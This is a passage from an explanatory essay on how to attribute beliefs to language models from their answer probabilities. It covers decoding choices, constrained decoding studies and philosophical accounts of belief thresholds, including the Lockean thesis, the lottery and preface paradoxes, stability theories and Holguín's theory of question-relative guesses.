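If the user wants only the architect's first name, John ranks first and has a majority, but if the user wants the full name, Peter Lang ranks first and no full name has a majority. Under the top-rank criterion, the model believes both that the architect's first name is John and that the architect is Peter Lang. Some philosophers accept that belief depends on the question in this way, a view discussed in a later section.

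The most probable text isn't always a good summary of a model's output, either. If the top token at every step has a probability of 0.42, the same as Canberra's, the most probable seven-token text has a probability of 0.42^7, or about 0.002. Aboulalaâ compares this to a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. All heads is the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses, but it comes up about once in 38,000 tries, and a typical sequence has around ten tails.

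Aboulalaâ points out that choosing the most probable text is the right rule only if an exact match counts as a complete success and everything else as a complete failure. An alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, gives partial credit. It draws samples from the model and outputs the candidate that is most similar to them on average. If the right first name earns half credit, John Hale scores 0.22 plus half of the 0.33 that the other two Johns share, or about 0.39, and beats Peter Lang's 0.30. If the right first name earns only a tenth, John Hale scores about 0.25 and Peter Lang wins. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the output depends on how much credit is given for a partial match.

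Assessing each claim separately makes more sense for long replies. A biography with ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.35 as a whole, so it fails the majority criterion even though every claim meets it. Farquhar and colleagues took 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and grouped them with the original claim by meaning. This method tests claims one at a time, but it also relies on a program to divide the text into claims and choose the questions for each.

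### Restricting the model to a list

Researchers can also avoid competition between wordings by allowing only one wording per answer. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a model's knowledge ordinary scoring misses because the model's answer doesn't match the answer key word for word. Accepting answers that look similar to the key doesn't solve this problem. In one of their examples, the key gives the owner of a Paris metro station as "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The wrong answer "Paris" resembles it more than the right answer "RATP Group" does.

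The researchers wrote 19,137 questions from YAGO, a curated database of facts, and gave each possible answer a single standard name based on its Wikipedia title. Their method has three steps:

1. A program collects every answer that YAGO contains for the same kind of question. If the question is which teams Lionel Messi has played for, the list includes the teams that other players in the database have played for.
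2. The program arranges the names on the list as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token.
3. The model answers the question, and at each step the program blocks all tokens that don't continue a branch. After a complete name, the model can stop or add another one.

They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model gives. Llama-3.1-70B scored 32.3 percent with ordinary decoding and 46.0 percent with the list. All eleven models in the study improved with the list. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0 percent with it, slightly more than the much larger 70B model scored without it. On questions from the KAMEL dataset, the 70B model's score rose from 8.7 to 32.0 percent.

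Wording explains only part of this gain. When the researchers replaced the short lists with one list of about 3.6 million names, Llama-3.1-70B scored 35.8 percent. So about 3.5 points of its 13.7-point gain came from restricting answers to standard names, and the other 10 came from narrowing the candidates to the right kind of answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, standard names accounted for more of the gain, about 8 of 12 points.

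A short list of possible answers gives the model information that it might not have used otherwise. One example in the study asks for the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*. The model answers "Punjabi" under ordinary decoding and "Hindi" when it chooses from a list. "Hindi" is correct, but it is a different answer, not another wording of "Punjabi". The list alone doesn't explain the model's results, because always guessing the most common answer for each kind of question scores only 5.1 percent. But part of what the study counts as underestimated knowledge is the ability to choose well from a list someone else prepared.

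Blocking tokens one at a time can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the list of allowed answers contains John Hale and Peter Lang but not the other two Johns. At the first step, "John" still has a higher probability than "Peter", 0.55 to 0.30, and after "John" the program allows only "Hale". Greedy decoding therefore outputs "John Hale", although the unrestricted model gives that whole name a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.30 for "Peter Lang". If the researcher compares whole names instead, "Peter Lang" ranks first with 0.30 out of 0.52, or 58 percent, but it has a majority only because the list leaves out other names.

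### How precise must the answer be?

Even with perfect grouping of wordings, someone has to decide how much detail an answer needs. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model spreads its probability over many dates:

| Level of detail | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 1 January 1940 | 0.07 |
| Year | 1936 | 0.35 |
| Decade | the 1930s | 0.80 |

Each level is a different partition, a set of mutually exclusive answers that cover every possibility. No single date in 1936 has a probability above 0.06, but the dates in that year add up to 0.35, so 1936 is the most probable year even though the most probable date is in 1940.

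No single date or year gets more than 50 percent, so only the decade meets the majority criterion. A broader answer is always at least as probable as any narrower one it includes, so anyone can get past 50 percent by asking for less detail, and "the twentieth century" would pass almost automatically. A researcher who reports that a model knows when the bridge opened because its answer has a majority also needs to report how precise that answer was.

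The top-rank criterion has a more serious problem here, because it accepts an answer at every level and the answers conflict. The bridge can't have opened both on 1 January 1940 and in 1936. The majority criterion avoids this problem as long as all the levels use the same underlying probabilities, because the probabilities of two conflicting answers can't add up to more than 1.

Questions often don't specify how detailed the answer should be, and automatic judges can then choose the wrong level of detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that answered that the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. In further samples, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Because the year alone doesn't entail the full date, the judge put the two kinds of answer into separate groups, and the method wrongly flagged the original answer as unreliable.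 The researchers take this as a sign that grouping requires judgement and depends on the context.

In medicine, the level of detail could affect which treatment ranks first. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, prompts a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or the same class of drugs, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict when two different drugs belong to the same class. Suppose a model gives aspirin a probability of 40 percent and two cholesterol-lowering statins 35 and 25 percent. Aspirin ranks first if each drug counts separately, but grouping the statins gives them a 60 percent majority.

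According to the study, semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That may be enough for comparing how uncertain a model is across many questions, but not for deciding whether the model knows which treatment to give, because two reasonable groupings can attribute different answers to it.

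## Why should belief require a probability above 50 percent?

Even after a researcher has settled which answers to count separately, the majority criterion needs a justification. The line could be at 40 percent or at 90. Most of the arguments for putting it at or above one half come from philosophers who study how a person's outright beliefs relate to her credences. Suppose a quiz contestant has these credences about the capital of Australia:

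| City | Credence |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 |
| Sydney | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | 0.12 |
| Perth | 0.08 |

This list contains only cities, unlike the next-token distribution in the first section, and its numbers are a person's credences rather than a model's output probabilities.

### The floor at one half

In the early 1990s the philosopher Richard Foley proposed that to believe something is just to be confident enough that it is true. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* distinguishes this Threshold View from a claim about rationality that Foley drew from it, that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to be confident enough that it is true. Foley named this second claim the Lockean thesis, after remarks by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Neither claim specifies how much confidence is enough. According to Silva, philosophers agree on little more than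 that the threshold lies in the range from 0.5 to 1.

Suppose the threshold for belief were 0.4 and someone had a credence of 0.45 that it would rain tomorrow. Her credence that it wouldn't rain would be 0.55, so she could rationally believe both that it would rain and that it wouldn't. A threshold of exactly 0.5 has the same problem if reaching it is enough, because heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5 on a fair coin toss. Requiring more than 0.5 avoids the problem because a proposition and its negation can't both have a probability above one half. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, therefore require a threshold strictly above one half.

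Most epistemologists would require more than a probability just above 50 percent. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín, 2022) describes a near-consensus that a rational believer needs clearly better evidence for a proposition than for its negation. However, Holguín argues that we can rationally *think* things that are much less probable. The next section covers this objection from best guesses.

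This argument compares each proposition with its negation, which suits a yes-or-no question. The quiz contestant's question has four possible answers. She gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.45 and its negation, "It's some other city", 0.55, but she gives each of the other cities less than Canberra. If she believes only the top-ranked answer to "Which city is the capital?", she never believes that two different cities are the capital. She contradicts herself only if she applies the same low threshold to every proposition, including "It isn't Canberra".

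So the argument rules out a general threshold of 0.5 or less, but not comparing the answers to one question. That comparison can give conflicting results when the question changes, however. If someone asks the contestant "Is it Canberra?", her top-ranked answer is "no", with a probability of 0.55. A defender of the top-rank criterion therefore has to let belief depend on the question or explain why one of the two questions takes priority.

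### Is a bare majority enough?

On a yes-or-no question, a threshold of one half leaves almost no room for being undecided. If a coin is slightly bent and someone's credence in heads is 0.51, by this standard she counts as believing it will land heads, and at 0.49 she counts as believing it will land tails. Most people would say she has no belief either way, which Jackson calls withholding. With a threshold of 0.9, she would withhold judgement whenever her credence was between 0.1 and 0.9.

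The way people make assertions also suggests a higher threshold for belief. Greco's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* compares saying that something is more likely than not, that it is very probable, that it is at least 99 percent probable, and that it is so. Each statement expresses more confidence than the one before. Someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery can properly make the first three statements about her ticket losing, but it would be odd for her to say outright that it will lose. If we should assert outright only what we believe, 99 percent isn't enough for belief.

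Everyday speech, however, suggests that finding something probable is enough for believing it. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst notes that it sounds strange to say that the dog is probably outside but that one doesn't think she is. Someone who sees a forecast with a 70 percent chance of rain can naturally say "I think it will rain". Dorst takes thinking and believing to be the same attitude, because it sounds just as strange to affirm one and deny the other.

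Greco agrees that "I believe" often signals caution, as when someone answers "Yes, I believe" to a question about whether the bank is open on Saturday. But he reserves "belief" for a state that feels just like knowing. So the disagreement over the threshold is partly about which attitude "belief" refers to. A threshold slightly above 50 percent fits what Dorst calls thinking fairly well, but it is a bad fit for Greco's stronger attitude, which is more closely tied to knowledge.

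### Lotteries, prefaces and long conjunctions

Even a very high threshold leads to a contradiction when someone combines her beliefs. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed this with a lottery. Suppose 100 tickets have equal chances and exactly one will win. Ticket 1 has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so with a threshold of 0.95 it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same holds for every other ticket. If it is also rational to believe that all of one's beliefs are true, then it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose, even though everyone knows that one will win.

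With a higher threshold, the paradox still arises in a bigger lottery. For any threshold t below 1, a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same contradiction, so a threshold of 0.999 requires more than 1,000 tickets.

A single belief causes no such problem, because anything that follows from it is at least as probable as the belief. The risk grows when a person combines several claims, as in the ten-claim biography in the previous section. If two claims each have a credence of 0.9, their joint credence can be as low as 0.8. Seven independent claims at 0.9 have a joint credence of about 0.48, so it is more likely than not that at least one is false. Silva calculates that the joint credence of twelve such claims is about 0.28.

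David Makinson's preface paradox relies on the same arithmetic. An author believes every statement in her book, but she knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one statement must be wrong. Silva's version replaces the book with 1,000 independent memories of what someone did last year. If her credence in each memory is 0.999, her credence that all of them are right is about 0.37. At 0.99 each, it is about 0.00004. She has excellent grounds for trusting each memory and also for thinking that at least one is mistaken.

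The lottery paradox challenges the idea that a high credence is *enough* for rational belief, since it would then be rational to believe of every ticket that it will lose. Silva uses the preface paradox to challenge whether a high credence is *necessary*. If it is rational to believe each of the 1,000 memories, and rational to believe the conjunction of one's beliefs, then it is rational to believe a conjunction that is very probably false.

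Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, used variants of both puzzles to chart how belief relates to degrees of confidence. A high enough threshold for belief guarantees that a given number of beliefs can all be true together. If each of n beliefs has a probability above (n − 1)/n, each has less than a 1/n chance of being false. The chances of error then add up to less than 1, which leaves some chance that all n beliefs are true. The required threshold is one half for two beliefs, two thirds for three, and 0.99 for a hundred.

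The quiz contestant shows that a threshold of one half doesn't guarantee consistent beliefs. Her credence that the capital is Canberra or Melbourne is 0.57, her credence that it is Canberra or Perth is 0.53, and her credence that it isn't Canberra is 0.55. Each exceeds one half, but they can't all be true, because if the capital isn't Canberra, the first claim makes it Melbourne and the second makes it Perth. Under the majority criterion, she never believes of two different cities that each is the capital, but if the criterion applies to every claim she can form about the cities, she has contradictory beliefs even with only four options.

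### Giving up conjunctions

Many defenders of the Lockean thesis respond that rational people need not believe the conjunction of their beliefs. On this view, the ticket holder can believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, explain that philosophers usually take the preface paradox to refute the Lockean thesis only if they also require belief in such conjunctions. But without this requirement, a person may rationally hold beliefs that she knows can't all be true. She also can't freely use several beliefs together as premises in an argument, which is one of the main things people do with beliefs.

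Dorst offers a positive argument for this view, based on accuracy. A person aims both to find the truth and to avoid error, and these aims conflict because she would find every truth by believing everything but avoid every error only by believing nothing. Suppose a true belief gains her G points, a false one loses her L points, and suspending judgement scores zero. If her credence in a claim is c, her expected score for believing it is cG − (1 − c)L. Believing the claim therefore has a higher expected score than suspending judgement when c is greater than L/(G + L).

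| Gain from a true belief | Loss from a false belief | Belief beats suspension above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

A Lockean threshold therefore follows from the relative importance of truth and error. Dorst credits Kenny Easwaran with proving this result first, but Easwaran wants to explain credences in terms of beliefs, whereas Dorst wants to do the reverse.

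The arithmetic alone allows a threshold below one half, as in the first row of the table, where it is one third. But someone with the values in that row could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. One belief would be true and the other false, so she would be certain to gain half a point overall by contradicting herself. To prevent this, a false belief must lose at least as many points as a true one gains, which puts the threshold at one half or higher. Anyone who cares more about finding truths than about avoiding errors has no reason, on grounds of accuracy alone, to accept that condition.

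In Kyburg's lottery, someone who believes of each of the 100 tickets that it will lose is right 99 times and wrong once. With the values in the third row, where the threshold is 0.80, she is certain to score 99 − 4 = 95 points, compared with zero if she suspended judgement on all of them. If she also believed that every ticket will lose, she would be certain to lose 4 points. So she does best by believing each claim but rejecting the conjunction, even though her beliefs are then inconsistent.

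In this calculation, each belief is scored separately, like the questions on an exam. A philosopher who thinks beliefs should fit together might deduct points for inconsistency. Dorst doesn't assume such a requirement at the start, because he wants to derive the rules of rational belief from accuracy. He argues that the Lockean thesis holds even without separate scoring. He also drops the assumption that every true belief is worth the same, so the threshold can vary with the proposition and the context. Tests that penalise wrong answers involve the same trade-off, and they matter for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

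Rejecting conjunctions doesn't solve every problem with the lottery, because many philosophers deny that it is rational to believe that any particular ticket will lose. Silva calls this the problem of merely statistical evidence. Suppose someone reads in a usually reliable newspaper that her football team lost. She would normally believe it, with a credence of, say, 0.98. But if the odds are her only evidence about a lottery ticket, she may hesitate to believe that it will lose, although her credence is 0.99. No threshold can make the belief with 0.98 rational but the one with 0.99 irrational. Dorst replies that people do believe that lottery tickets will lose, since most of us, if asked about a friend's ticket, would say we think it will lose.

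### Requiring certainty

Greco avoids the lottery paradox by raising the threshold to 1. A person with a credence of 0.99 that a ticket will lose then doesn't believe it will lose, and the same is true in a larger lottery, where her credence is higher but still below 1. If she has a credence of 1 in each of several claims, she also has a credence of 1 in their conjunction, so she believes that too. Her beliefs are consistent as long as her credences obey the rules of probability.

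The obvious objection is that hardly anyone is completely certain of anything. Greco replies that people can't keep track of every logical possibility, so they ignore most of them. On his view, a person's beliefs determine which possibilities she takes seriously, and she then divides her credence among only those.

Suppose someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in sunshine, and ignores the possibility that the forecast is a hoax. The forecast is genuine in every scenario she considers, so her credence that it is genuine is 1, although she has never proved it. If a friend tells her about a string of fake forecasts, she may start to take that possibility seriously, and her credence will then drop below 1. Certainty in this sense depends on the situation and is easier to have than certainty that would survive any challenge.

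This view still has trouble with the preface. An author who is certain of each of her 1,000 statements is also certain that they are all true, so she can't also admit that one may be wrong. To admit it, she has to consider possibilities she was ignoring while she wrote the book. Silva mentions a different concern, that a growing number of philosophers regard belief and credence as separate attitudes with separate functions. If they are right, even a credence of 1 isn't the same as a belief.

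If belief required a probability of 1, the quiz contestant would believe only that the capital is one of the four cities. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so none of its answers could reach 1 unless someone first decided which possibilities to ignore.

### Beliefs that survive new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and logician, proposed a rule that allows beliefs with a credence below 1 but keeps them consistent, even when combined. He starts from propositions that *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) describes as having resiliently high credence. Such a proposition is probable now and stays probable no matter what compatible information the person learns.

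With a threshold of one half, there is a simple test. A set of possibilities is stable if each possibility in it is more probable than everything outside the set combined. For the contestant, the candidates are:

| Set | Least probable member | Everything outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.55 | no |
| Canberra, Sydney | 0.35 | 0.20 | yes |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.12 | 0.08 | yes |
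| all four cities | 0.08 | 0 | yes |

The most specific belief that the stability rule supports is the smallest stable set, which here is "Canberra or Sydney", with a credence of 0.80. The top-rank criterion selects Canberra, the majority criterion selects no single city, and the stability rule narrows the answer to two cities.

To see why the test looks at the least probable member, suppose the contestant learns that the capital isn't Canberra, which is the most damaging news still compatible with "Canberra or Sydney". Her credence in Sydney rises to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, so the belief stays above 50 percent. "Canberra or Melbourne" also starts above 50 percent, at 0.57, but the same news lowers it to 0.12/0.55, or about 0.22, because Melbourne contributed only 0.12 of the original 0.57.

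A single answer is stable exactly when its probability is above one half, because it has to be more probable than all the other answers combined. Leitgeb's theory therefore gives a good reason for the majority criterion when the belief is a single answer. At 0.42 or 0.45, Canberra is the most probable answer, but evidence that only ruled out Melbourne and Perth would take it above one half. Someone who already believed it could also stop giving it more than one half without learning anything against Canberra in particular.

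She might discover, for instance, that her atlas is unreliable about capitals in general. Stability protects a belief only against news that rules out some of the listed cities, so it doesn't cover this discovery. An answer with a probability above 50 percent stays above 50 percent after news that rules out only other cities.

Leitgeb's definition also allows higher thresholds. With a threshold of 0.75, each member of the set must be more than three times as probable as everything outside it combined. "Canberra or Sydney" then fails, because 0.35 is less than three times 0.20, and the contestant believes only that the capital is one of the four. Researchers have begun to look for similar stability in language models.

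### When a threshold keeps beliefs consistent

In 2025, Flaminio and colleagues approached the same problem from the Lockean side, asking when the beliefs above a threshold are deductively closed, meaning that they include everything that follows logically from them. They say a probability distribution has a step at a possibility if there are less probable possibilities and it is more probable than all of them combined. If every possibility has a nonzero probability, some threshold between one half and 1 produces closed beliefs that go beyond logical truths exactly when the distribution has a step.

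The contestant's credences have two steps. Sydney is a step because its 0.35 exceeds the combined 0.20 of Melbourne and Perth, and Melbourne is a step because its 0.12 exceeds Perth's 0.08. Canberra isn't a step, because its 0.45 is less than the combined 0.55 of the other three cities. If reaching the threshold counts as belief, the Sydney step gives a threshold that works at 0.80, and the Melbourne step gives one at 0.92.

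A higher threshold doesn't always make beliefs more coherent. At a threshold of 0.85, the contestant believes that the capital is Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne (credence 0.92) and that it is Canberra, Sydney or Perth (credence 0.88). Together, these beliefs imply that it is Canberra or Sydney, but she doesn't believe that, because her credence in it is only 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 fixes the problem because she then believes the conclusion too, and raising it to 0.90 also fixes it because she no longer holds the second belief.

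The required probability also rises with the number of answers a belief leaves open. If a person's most specific belief leaves n answers open, each must be more probable than all the excluded answers combined, so the belief needs a probability above n/(n + 1). This threshold is one half only when the belief settles on a single answer. It is two thirds for two answers and about 0.91 for ten.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, a July 2026 workshop paper, that this approach and Leitgeb's yield the same sets of beliefs. Every closed set of Lockean beliefs comes from a stable set at threshold one half, and every such stable set produces closed Lockean beliefs if the threshold equals the set's probability. A Lockean who wants to believe the conjunctions of their beliefs therefore has to adjust the threshold to the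 distribution instead of choosing one number in advance for every question.

In a fair lottery, all the tickets are equally probable, so the distribution has no steps. The ticket holder believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about whether any particular ticket will, which resolves Kyburg's paradox. This solution depends heavily on the tickets being equally probable. Suppose one of 100 tickets has a 0.001 chance of winning and the other 99 have an equal chance of about 0.01 each. Those 99 form a stable set, so she can believe that the less probable ticket will lose, with a credence of 0.999. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets, she can't believe that a given ticket will lose, even though her credence that it will is higher, at 0.9999.

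Stability also depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities. Suppose the contestant is about to toss a fair coin and considers each city together with heads or tails. Her four possibilities become eight, each with half the credence of the original city. "Canberra or Sydney" now covers four possibilities, and the least probable has a credence of 0.175, which is less than the total of 0.20 outside the set. The set is therefore no longer stable, and only the full set of eight is. She loses her belief that the capital is Canberra or Sydney, although the coin is irrelevant to the question and her credence in that belief is still 0.80.

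## Can a best guess below 50 percent be a belief?

According to the arguments in the previous section, the threshold for rational belief is one half or higher. Since 2016, several philosophers have argued that belief in the everyday sense has no such threshold. In their view, a person can rationally believe an answer she considers probably false, as long as she considers every rival answer even less probable. If they are right, the top-rank criterion is closer to the ordinary meaning of "believe" than the majority criterion is.

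### Weak belief

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre opened this debate with *Belief is Weak* (2016). They argue that believing something takes less evidence than asserting it, though many epistemologists assume it takes as much, and that thinking something likely may be enough to believe it. Their reason is that "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. Clarke (2022) sets out this argument in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* in order to resist it.

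"Likely" here can mean more likely than the alternatives. In an example credited to Jeremy Goodman, three horses have 45, 28 and 27 percent chances of winning. It seems fine to say "I believe horse A will win", even though A will probably lose.

One objection is that "I believe" in sentences like these only softens the claim that follows, rather than reporting a belief. The philosopher Jason Stanley argued this in 2008. Hawthorne and his co-authors reply that what "believe" means would then differ widely from how people use it, with no systematic explanation. Clarke supplies one. A speaker who asserts something already conveys that she believes it, so "I believe" looks redundant. The listener looks for a reason she added it, and may infer that she is giving only a personal view.

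Clarke adds that a sentence can be acceptable because of what it conveys, even if it is literally false. Thaddeus Stevens supposedly told Abraham Lincoln that a senator would not steal a red-hot stove. The remark conveyed that the senator was a thief, and it would have been acceptable even if he would have stolen the stove. Likewise, "I believe horse A will win" might be acceptable from someone who doesn't believe it.

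Holguín accepts that "I think" can work as a hedge, but argues that it does so because thinking something takes so little evidence. First-person sentences fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right. A report about someone else, such as "She thinks horse A will win", is harder for Clarke to explain, because it sounds natural even though it doesn't soften the speaker's own claim.

Hawthorne and his co-authors have a second linguistic argument. "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". "Want" and "advise" behave this way too, but "need" and "command" don't, which suggests that only verbs for weak attitudes allow this reading. Clarke replies that the pattern varies too much between languages to be evidence about the attitudes themselves. For example, English "hope" allows the reading but German "hoffen" doesn't. Rothschild has since conceded that this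 argument is only suggestive.

### Forty-eight tickets

Holguín developed these observations into a full theory in 2022. Holguín presents it as a theory of *thinking* that something is so, but it also covers belief if thinking and believing are the same attitude. Like Dorst, Holguín finds the linguistic evidence that they are the same strong. Clarke offers a counterexample, a detective looking for a missing person who says, "I think he's dead, but I won't believe it until I see the body."

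Holguín's central case is a lottery with 100 tickets. One person, A, holds 48 of them, and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks "Who do you think will win?", "A" is a reasonable answer, even though A has only a 48 percent chance.

People don't accept the assumption in every question about who will win. If someone asks "Who are you sure will win?", the natural reply is "No one". It is also fine to say "I think A will win" when nobody has asked. Both points count against the objection that people answer "Who do you think will win?" with a name only because the question assumes they think somebody will win.

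"I don't know" would be a reasonable answer too. Holguín agrees, and points out that it would still be reasonable if A held 99 of the 100 tickets. That wouldn't make it irrational to think that A will win, so being free to answer "I don't know" doesn't count against belief at 48 percent either. It does create a difficulty for the top-rank criterion, because if a person may always decline to form a view, ranking an answer first permits her to believe it but doesn't show that she does.

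The same reasoning extends to much lower probabilities. Suppose A holds 10 tickets in a 1,000-ticket lottery and 990 other people hold one each. A's chance of winning is only 1 percent, but that is ten times anyone else's, and Holguín considers "A" an acceptable answer to "Who do you think will win?" Larger lotteries can bring A's chance arbitrarily close to zero. Holguín grants that agnosticism may become more attractive as A's chance or lead shrinks. The claim that someone may believe A will win is much less convincing at 1 percent than at 48 percent, but the 48-ticket case is enough to challenge a 50 percent threshold.

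### When more confidence means less belief

A lower threshold wouldn't rescue the Lockean thesis, the view that belief is rational above some level of credence. Holguín imagines two people who have heard different expert forecasts for the same race:

| | Horse A | Horse B | Horse C | May think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 35% | 25% | A will win |
| Second person | 45% | 50% | 5% | B will win |

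The second person is more confident in horse A than the first, with a credence of 0.45 rather than 0.40. Yet only the first may think that A will win, because the second considers another horse more likely to win. A minimum credence for belief can't explain this difference, since 0.45 would meet any minimum that 0.40 meets.

The problem also affects Dorst's version of the Lockean thesis, in which the threshold can vary with the proposition and the context, because the proposition here is the same for both people and the context can be too. A Lockean could let the threshold rise with the probability of the strongest rival answer, but belief would then depend on a comparison between answers, which is Holguín's view.

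Someone who accepts the majority criterion can avoid the problem more easily. They can deny that either person believes any horse will win, because no horse in the table has more than 50 percent. The two races are therefore a problem only for people who already allow some beliefs held with 50 percent confidence or less.

Strong rivals also affect how likely an outcome feels, according to a 1998 study by Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells that Holguín cites. People tend to judge an outcome more likely when the remaining probability is spread over many weak rivals than when one strong rival has most of it, even if the outcome's own probability doesn't change. Windschitl and Wells called this the alternative-outcomes effect. For example, a woman with 42 of 100 raffle tickets would tend to feel more hopeful if 58 other people held one ticket each than if one person held all 58.

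This effect suggests that people normally compare an outcome with its rivals when they judge its chances, and that philosophers didn't invent the comparison. The comparison may not be rational, though, because the raffle player has a 42 percent chance in both cases and ought to sell her tickets for the same price.

### James Bond and the question being asked

Holguín concludes that people think things relative to a question, which he treats as a partition. His first rule is that a person may think whatever follows from her best guess about the answer together with everything she is sure of. If several answers tie for first, her best guess is that one of them is right.

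If the question is "Which horse will win?", the first person in the table may therefore think that A will win. If the question is instead "Will A win?", there are only two answers, and "no" leads by 60 percent to 40, so she may think that A won't win. She may not think both in answer to the same question, so she avoids the contradiction that a low threshold would allow.

In the clearest example, people are searching for James Bond, and according to their sources there is a 40 percent chance that he is in London and a 20 percent chance for each of three German cities.

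| Question | Probabilities | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is he in? | London 0.4, Berlin 0.2, Frankfurt 0.2, Munich 0.2 | London |
| Which country is he in? | United Kingdom 0.4, Germany 0.6 | Germany |

The searchers can sensibly answer "We think he's in London" to the first question and "We think he's in Germany" to the second. So it seems they may think that Bond is in London but not that he is in the United Kingdom, even though they know London is there. That would violate closure, the principle that a person may believe anything that follows from what she may believe.

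According to Holguín, closure holds as long as the question stays the same, and it only appears to fail because we change the question halfway through. When the question is which city Bond is in, the searchers may think that he is in London, and therefore that he is in the United Kingdom. When the question is which country he is in, they may think that he is in Germany, and therefore that he isn't in London. For each question, their guess and their certainties leave a set of possibilities open, and they may think whatever is true in all of them. Anything that follows from those claims is also true in all of those possibilities, so they may think that too.

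Holguín treats the lottery paradox in the same way. Suppose a lottery has a hundred tickets. Relative to the question "Will ticket 1 win?", a person may think that ticket 1 will lose. She may think the same of each other ticket, but each time relative to a different question. Relative to any single question, she cannot think of every ticket that it will lose and also think that some ticket will win. She can therefore combine her beliefs freely within one question, which many Lockeans have to deny.

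A drawback of this view is that it requires ordinary speakers to be largely unaware of how "think" works. Nobody would say "I think Bond is in London rather than Berlin, but I also think he's in Germany rather than the United Kingdom", although each half is true relative to its own question, the first about cities and the second about countries. Someone who answered "London" and then "Germany" would seem not to know which country London is in. Holguín replies that people overlook similar shifts in other words. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, even though Ann could learn Finnish and currently speaks only English. He adds that every theory has to explain why each answer about Bond is acceptable on its own.

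The practical problem may be larger. A spy chief who sends one team to London and asks the German police to watch the border acts sensibly on both guesses, but she can't use "He's in London" and "He's in Germany" as premises in the same plan. Holguín's theory keeps closure within a question but doesn't license combining beliefs that answer different questions. The same restriction would apply to the earlier town-hall example, where the most probable first name and the most probable full name conflicted.

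### Which questions count?

If belief depends on the question, a carefully chosen question could make almost anything believable. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) gives the example of a forced choice between "The moon is made of green cheese" and "The next seven cars I see out this window will all be green Toyotas". The second is the reasonable choice, although both are almost certainly false. Horowitz uses guesses to measure the accuracy of credences, so she only needs to claim that the second is the right choice, not that anyone who chooses it believes it.

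Holguín avoids that result by requiring the answers to cover every possibility. The question about cheese and Toyotas then needs a third answer, "neither", which is much more likely than the other two. Without this requirement, a person could rationally believe anything she gave a nonzero credence, because she could compare it with "2 + 2 = 5".

But a question whose answers cover every possibility can still be artificial. Take the quiz contestant from the previous section, who gave Canberra 0.45 and Perth, her least probable city, only 0.08. Suppose she is about to roll a die, and someone asks her to choose one answer from a list containing Perth and every pairing of another city with a number on the die. Canberra's 0.45 splits into six answers of 0.075 each, and Sydney and Melbourne split into even smaller ones, so Perth ranks first with 0.08.

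Holguín says there seems to be no context in which someone may think that the horse least likely to win will win. To keep that judgement, his theory needs a way to exclude questions like the one with the die. He relies on context to supply the question, and ordinary conversations rarely raise such strange questions, but the definition of a partition doesn't exclude them.

### Guesses that skip a better answer

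Holguín revised his first rule because it permits too much. Suppose four horses, A, B, C and D, have chances of winning of 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent. A cautious person can sensibly say "There's no horse in particular I think will win, but I think it will be A or B". It would be strange to say "There's no horse in particular I think will win, but I think it will be A or C", because that leaves out B, which is more likely to win than C.

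The first rule can't explain why the second remark is strange. Her best guess is A, and "A or C" follows from "A", so the rule permits her to think "A or C". It doesn't require her to think that A will win.

In the final theory, a person may think whatever follows from her certainties and the guess she actually makes, which is the most specific answer she accepts. The guess must be *cogent*, meaning that every answer she includes is more probable than every answer she leaves out. Only four guesses are cogent in this race: "A", "A or B", "A, B or C", and "one of the four". She may think "A or C" if her guess is "A", but she may not make "A or C" her guess.

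Two people with identical credences can therefore think different things. One may think that A will win while the other has no view, and neither makes a mistake. Holguín infers that credences don't determine a person's view and that people partly choose what they think, much as someone calling a coin toss chooses heads or tails. The choice can be automatic and unconscious.

Belief in this sense explains very little behaviour. Holguín accepts that the two people would place the same bets, and that neither would assert that A will win or rely on it in making plans. The only relevant difference in their behaviour is what they say when they report their own thoughts. He concludes that if this is what belief is, almost every existing theory of belief is wrong. A philosopher who wants belief to explain action could just as well conclude that Holguín has described something other than belief.

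### Trading accuracy for detail

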